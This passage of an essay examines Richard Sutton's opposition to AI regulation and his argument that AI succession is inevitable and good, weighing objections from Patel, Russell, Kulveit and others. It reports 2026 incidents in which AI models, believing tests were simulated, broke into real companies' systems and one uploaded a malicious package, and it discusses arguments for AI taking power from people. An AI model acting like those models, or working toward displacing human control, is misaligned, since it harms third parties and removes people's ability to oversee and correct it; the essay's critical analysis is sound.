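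This outcome depends on advanced AI staying expensive and hard to copy. Carvalho's argument does not assume it is inevitable, and he sees competition policy as a critical remedy. Breaking up a monopoly requires a government strong enough to do it, which is awkward for anyone who opposes central authority. But the policy spreads power, and Sutton already accepts that governments may punish those who disrupt cooperation.

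### Openmind and open research

Sutton's contribution to keeping power dispersed is the Openmind Research Institute. The Peak reported that it began work in Edmonton in late 2023 with $4.8 million from the Chinese technology company Huawei. Neither Openmind nor Huawei would claim intellectual property rights, according to Academica's *UAlberta professor launches Openmind Research Institute with Huawei funding*. Canada had restricted Huawei's work with universities in 2021, but the company could still fund individual researchers. Openmind insisted that Huawei could not influence its research.

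In 2025 Sutton said that the Openmind institute would probably move its headquarters to Singapore, where researchers don't have to sign agreements to withhold results from particular countries. He told 金 that by July 2026 Openmind was working with a company in Beijing on a "robot kindergarten", a laboratory for robots tough enough to learn by trial and error for months instead of days.

Open research prevents anyone from owning an idea, but it doesn't give everyone the means to use it. A company with a hundred times more computing power can read the same papers and do much more with them. The 20-watt agent that Sutton is trying to build at Oak Lab would narrow this gap more than openness alone, because cheap AI would remove one of the conditions for Carvalho's scenario. But cheap AI would also make limits on computing power nearly useless, and a dangerous system would be as cheap to run as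 a helpful one.

### Whether it is too early to regulate

Sutton told BTA in Heidelberg that it was "far too early for regulation about AI" and that he wanted permissionless innovation, which lets people develop a technology without first getting official approval. He described his views as libertarian. He said that most current AI is computation, not true intelligence, and that he did not know how anyone could regulate something truly intelligent.

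Together, these two reasons imply that there is no good time to regulate. Sutton argues that present systems are not intelligent enough to need rules, and he forecasts that later ones will be more powerful than the people who would write the rules. His objection that it is "too early" to regulate therefore amounts to opposing regulation at any time, unless he can say what would have to happen first.

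A year after he spoke, AI models broke into real companies' systems. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

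These incidents partly support Sutton's view that the dangers of AI come from people. At Anthropic, people made the configuration error and told the models that nothing was real. But Anthropic also judged the models' behavior misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. These models may not have been intelligent by Sutton's definition, but they still entered the companies' systems.

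If the dangers come from people, that is a reason to regulate people. Safety laws apply to developers, who can be careless or dishonest like anyone else. In Singapore, Sutton advised changing the world in which AI systems operate, and a law that makes developers more careful is one way to do that.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued at a technology festival in 2023 that AI should be tested before use. He asked the audience whether they would board an untested plane, and said that "even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems", according to Fortune (2023). He was addressing governments and the industry in general, not Sutton.

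The history of flight gives Sutton some support. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 without a license, and the United States had no federal law on aircraft safety until 1926. Early aviation might have developed more slowly under regulation. But crashes in those years mostly killed people who had chosen to fly, while the companies that AI models broke into had not agreed to take part in any experiment.

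Sutton could leave such cases to the courts. Breaking into a computer system is already illegal, and a company that suffers damage can sue. Developers could then innovate without asking permission but would have to pay for the harm they cause. The three state laws are compatible with this approach, and their reporting rules could help, since victims can't sue over a break-in they don't know about. The rules may not help much, though, because a duty to report "critical" incidents might not cover one that caused little damage. Courts also couldn't remedy the permanent loss of control that Hinton fears.

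### Who benefits from fear

Sutton's last argument concerns the motives of those who spread fear of AI. In September 2025 he told the Shanghai conference by video that this fear was, in the words of the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global voices gather in Shanghai as Inclusion Conference opens* (2025), "stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it". Xinmin Evening News adds that he meant fears of bias and unemployment as well as extinction. Neither report mentions him naming anyone or giving evidence.

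Sutton had spoken more openly to Brownell in 2023, after refusing Bengio's request to sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. He called the public statements on AI risk a "concerted effort" to change what people consider politically acceptable. He had read books by three leading writers on the subject, Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Max Tegmark, and found their scenarios implausible. "I look for it, and I do not see an argument," he said. He thought people were using every means they could to create fear.

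The evidence about money comes from Brownell, not Sutton. She found that the donor Open Philanthropy had funded both the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, and the Center for AI Safety, which published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Open Philanthropy also paid the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate. Kyunghyun Cho, a researcher at New York University, believed such funding was influencing which topics younger academics chose.

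The people involved replied to Brownell's questions, not to Sutton. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said the institute had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020. Bengio said he was not affiliated with either organization and that his work on the letters was essential to protect democracy and society. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian AI safety group and had received two grants totaling $104,000 from a related fund, agreed that it was fair to question people's motives. He described the people he had met in the movement as mostly "well-meaning nerds".

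Brownell's findings show that the campaign was organized and well funded, but they don't show that the warnings are false or that the donors profit from fear, since the donors were giving money away. Sutton still has to answer Hinton's argument about subgoals on its merits, regardless of who funds the conferences where people repeat it.

Some people also benefit from a lack of fear about AI. Russell said that technology companies had spent decades telling governments that regulation stifles innovation, Fortune reported. Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere sells AI, called stoking existential fear a distraction, according to the Ottawa Business Journal. Sutton was raising money for Oak Lab in July 2026, and a young AI company has good reason to prefer light regulation. But he had opposed the pause three years before he founded Oak Lab, so the company can't be the source of his views.

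## The argument for AI succession and the responses to it

Sutton opposes limits on AI even though he expects AI to take power from people. He claims that AI succession will happen, that it can be good, and that people should not resist it. Each claim needs its own argument, because succession could be certain but terrible, and even a good succession could be worth delaying.

Sutton held versions of these views well before the current boom. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he asked the audience at a 2015 talk to suppose that everything failed and AI killed everyone, and then asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". On July 7, 2023, he gave a keynote titled "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The keynote appears in his own list of talks, reproduced on a Korean blog, *Richard Sutton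 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*. Jacobin reported that he said that month that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

The Korean blog also reviews a talk from six weeks earlier, in which Sutton traced the fear of AI to a history of strong tribes enslaving or massacring weak ones. People now expect AI to do the same to them, he argued. He did not accept that people must therefore control AI solely for their own benefit, and he predicted a richer and more interesting world.

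### Whether succession will happen

Sutton gave Patel an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organization runs the world, and people do not agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will pass to AI or to augmented humans. Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion.

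Two leaders tried to change the situation that the first step describes. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The agreement they sought did not yet exist, so for now their appeals support Sutton's point.

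But the argument works only if the lack of agreement lasts until someone builds superintelligence, and governments can agree on one danger without agreeing on how to run the world. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every UN member has since ratified it. AI is a harder case, because manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals and nothing substitutes for superintelligence. Still, the first step describes a political situation that people can change, and Sutton helps keep his own premise true by arguing against changing it.

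The premise that researchers will "eventually" understand intelligence is hard to dispute because it sets no deadline. The argument doesn't need this premise, since companies have built very capable language models without knowing in detail how they work, and superintelligence could be built the same way.

The third step is also plausible, because human ability is not a natural limit for machines. Patel mentioned AlphaGo, a program that could beat any human at the board game Go, and its successor AlphaZero, which could beat AlphaGo every time. Competing companies and countries have a strong reason to keep improving AI past human ability. An effective agreement could still stop them, so this step depends on the first.

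The fourth step is the weakest. Humans dominate other animals largely through intelligence, but the most intelligent humans do not rule the rest. Physicists designed the atomic bomb, and politicians decided whether to use it. Power among people also comes from property, law, force and having many supporters.

Sutton could answer that a superintelligence would differ from people far more than a physicist differs from a president. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. An agent with much more of that ability would be better at gaining power if it wanted to, and it might want to for the reasons Hinton gives in his argument about subgoals. Sutton's case for succession therefore depends on a premise close to the one that alarms Hinton.

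"Inevitable" is also a strong word for an argument with four steps. If someone is 90% sure of each step, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. At 95%, it is about 81%. Succession could also happen some other way, so its overall probability may be higher, but these four steps make it likely at best.

The conclusion is also very broad. It covers both a world in which people with brain implants hold office and a world with no people, so even fully accepting the argument gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Sutton told Patel that the possibilities include good and bad outcomes.

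### Whether it would be good

Sutton has two reasons for welcoming succession. First, people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so building a mind would be a triumph for science and the humanities. Second, he takes what he calls the point of view of the universe and divides its history into four stages: dust, then stars, then life on the planets that stars made possible, and now designed entities.

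Sutton describes the last transition as one from replication to design. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents can produce an intelligent child without being able to explain its intelligence. Designers who understood intelligence could alter it in new ways and at different speeds, and their AI systems could then design others. In the abstract for his UCLA talk, Sutton called AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and said people should in that case welcome it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

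The words "in which case" link the forecast that succession is inevitable to the recommendation that we be proud of it, but the forecast doesn't support the recommendation. Aging is also inevitable, and people don't have to be proud of it. The earlier transitions don't justify pride in this one either. Nobody lost anything when dust became stars, but this is the first transition in which the previous stage includes beings who care what happens to them.

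The contrast between replication and design is also less sharp than Sutton suggests. His method requires developers to design a learning procedure and choose a reward, but the agent gets its knowledge from experience, so a developer could understand the procedure perfectly and still not know what the agent would do after ten years of learning. Digital minds would also be very good at replication. Earlier in the interview, Sutton imagined an AI using extra computing power to copy itself and sending the copy to study something else. If AI systems can do this, the ones that copy themselves most will become the most numerous, whatever their designers wanted.

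Sutton told Patel that people can regard AI systems as their offspring and celebrate their achievements, or regard them as alien and be horrified. He said it felt to him like a choice, which puzzled him because people hold such attitudes so strongly. The puzzle is deeper for him than for most people because he and Haas had argued in Toronto in 2023 that motivation is involuntary. If they were right, people can't simply decide to be proud of being replaced.

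Sutton could draw a partial answer from reinforcement learning. An agent does not choose its rewards, but it revises its estimates of how much reward a situation will bring. Someone horrified by AI may be predicting a future without the things they love, and good experiences with AI could change that prediction. But in that case the horror should fade only if the evidence improves, so it is a mistake to tell people to feel pride before it does.

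"Biological extinction, that's not the point," Sutton told Jacobin, adding that the light of humanity, meaning its understanding, intelligence and consciousness, could "go on without meat humans". This position is more considered than indifference to human death, but it requires the successors to be conscious, and nothing in the four steps implies that they would be. An unconscious superintelligence would gain power just as easily. Even conscious successors would not make up for the loss to people who died in the transition. In 2026 Sutton denied that his work would make humans irrelevant, so he doesn't seem to expect extinction, but he has not ruled it out or treated it as a decisive objection.

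Russell uses a different standard. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he looks for a mathematical problem such that, however well a machine solves it, people are guaranteed to be happy with the result. A fixed objective fails this test because a system told to prevent climate change, for example, might do so by eliminating the people who cause it. Russell cites "the kind of souped-up RL system that Rich Sutton and others are imagining" as an example of a system that, unlike today's language models, optimizes a fixed objective. A future without people fails Russell's standard because nobody is left to be happy with it, but Sutton could call that future a success if the machines understood enough.

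### Patel's objections

Patel agreed that succession was coming but doubted that kinship should reassure anyone. He said the Nazis were human, yet people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing them power. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or nation states.

That reply shows that people may have less to lose than they think, but it doesn't show that the new rulers would be any better. It also overlooks that even a dictator depends on soldiers, workers and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. A government of AI systems that did all this work themselves would not depend on people.

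Sutton then said that attitudes to succession depend on how people feel about change, and that he was open to change because he thought the present state of the world was "pretty bad". Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know what was going to replace him.

In response, Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good but warned them against feeling entitled to it because they were here first. He advised them to work on goals they can control, such as their lives and families. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go one's own way, since other people want different futures, which leads to conflict. But this criticism also applies to AI developers. Anyone who builds a superintelligence imposes a future on billions of people who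 did not ask for it, and does so more effectively than someone who only signs a letter calling for a pause.

Patel's last objection used Sutton's comparison with children. Good parents, Patel argued, don't plan for their son to become president, but they try to give him values that would make him behave well if he did. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but said that parents manage to teach honesty and a refusal to do harm without settling what true morality is, and that this might be a reasonable target for AI. Sutton did not object. He added that change should be voluntary, and said "That's all good."

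The exchange brought Sutton close to accepting a modest form of alignment. He had made a similar concession in a remark quoted in Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, saying that people guide and teach their children, who eventually "grow into their own beings", and that AI will be no different. However, children are born with much of what parents rely on when they teach, including affection and a dislike of pain, whereas an artificial agent has only the reward its developers give it. The comparison is therefore a reason to take more care over an AI's values than over a child's.

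### Whether people should resist

Some influential people in technology go at least as far as Sutton. Google co-founder Larry Page has called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "speciesist", according to Jacobin. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that David A. Price named this camp the "cheerful apocalyptics" in a Wall Street Journal essay. Bengio told CNBC that people who would be happy to see machines replace humanity are a fringe but "can have a lot of power", Futurism reported.

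Faggella, who interviewed Sutton in 2024, is harsher about humans than Sutton is. Kulveit quotes Faggella as hoping for an AI that is "above man as man is above rodents" and saying that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. Sutton told Patel that humanity's record was far from perfect but that it might be the best thing there has been.

Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, considers such views false and dangerous, but mainly tries to explain why they spread. Kulveit argues that people who build AI usually know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but also want to think of themselves as good. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir eases this conflict, because it lets them see themselves as heroes. Kulveit lists Sutton's comparison of AI to children among the ideas that serve this purpose.

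One reader of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that anyone can explain away an opponent's belief this way, and that some people might believe in AI catastrophe because they enjoy having secret knowledge. Kulveit replied that ethics and long-range forecasting are hard enough that people can find impressive reasons for almost any position, and that hardly any philosophers endorse the reasons given for AI succession. The reader's objection still holds if the explanation is meant to refute successionism. It also applies to Sutton's claim that people who benefit from fear of AI are spreading it.

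Kulveit's direct argument against succession is stronger. He accepts that humanity might one day want to hand over to something else, but thinks it should first become much wiser, both individually and collectively. He also accuses defenders of succession of defending the modest claim that some form of succession may happen and could even be desirable, and then acting as if they had shown that the form likely to happen without intervention is good.

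Sutton's advice not to resist is open to this charge. His four steps support, at most, the claim that some succession will happen eventually. They do not show that it has to happen this century, or that people can't influence what kind of AI takes over. A delay of 50 years would be consistent with every step and matter a great deal to people alive now. Sutton himself said that people should try to make the future good, and stopping a bad version of succession is one way to do that.

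### Handing over to one benevolent AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly over whether people should give up control to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this was safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that people would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. A company slide from several years earlier described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

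Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Amodei had also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even when they made worse decisions. Mills reports the view of a group of employees and some of Amodei's remarks, which are far from a company plan to install an AI ruler.

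Sutton agrees with the supporters of a handover that AI will end up with much of the power, but he disagrees with them about almost everything else. Their argument rests on performance. They say, for example, that people should drive much less once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer. But a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, and the car has no goals of its own, unlike the agents Sutton discusses.

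The supporters also require AI to prove itself better at a job before it takes over. Sutton has no such requirement, because he expects power to go to the most intelligent whether or not they have earned anyone's trust. But he would reject the god in the box, because a single AI that made everyone's decisions, however kindly, would be the most complete form of centralized control. He wants many AI systems with different goals, none of which rules the others.

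### What would stop one AI from dominating

This hope is hard to reconcile with his fourth step. If the most intelligent beings gain power over everyone else, the most intelligent AI should gain power over the other AI systems, which would produce the single dominant entity that Sutton calls dystopia. A small advantage could be enough. If two AI systems start with equal resources, and one increases its resources by 12% a year and the other by 10%, then after a century the first has about six times as much as the second, or 86% of the total.

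Sutton suggested one possible limit when he and Patel discussed how an AI might send out copies of itself and then absorb what they had learned. The returning information could contain viruses or hidden goals that might take over the AI. "You can lose your mind this way," he said. Very large unified minds might therefore be unstable. He presented this as a serious concern but did not claim to know how it would turn out. Such instability would not rule out domination, since a ruler can command others without absorbing their minds.

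Rivals could also join forces against the leader, as in the reef and jungle model. Then the fastest-growing AI would gain until the others stopped it, and no single system would win. But if less intelligent beings can hold back the most intelligent one, people might be able to hold back AI, and succession would no longer be inevitable.

Sutton can avoid this problem if AI systems differ little from one another but enormously from people. AI systems could then restrain one another, but people could not restrain any of them. Both of his predictions would hold, but people would depend entirely on the AI systems' goodwill or rivalries.

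### Voluntary and inevitable

Sutton told Patel that any change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. But he had begun the discussion by saying succession was inevitable, and it is hard to see how people could consent to a change they can't prevent.

The two statements are compatible if "voluntary" describes individual decisions. Nobody had to buy a car in the twentieth century, but so many people did that towns spread out and life without one became difficult. Similarly, each person could freely choose whether to augment their brain or let an AI run their business, and those who refused would still lose power to those who accepted, without having agreed to lose it.

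A stronger kind of consent would need a way for humanity to decide together, and Sutton claims in his first step that none exists. Even the weaker kind needs protection, because someone has to stop a powerful AI, or its owner, from taking what people have refused to give. Sutton accepts that governments may punish those who disrupt cooperation, so he could let them provide this protection. But they could do so only while they were stronger than the AI systems they policed, and in his fourth step he predicts that this will not last. If he means the condition seriously, people must also be free to refuse succession and to act on that refusal, which is the resistance he advised against in 2023.
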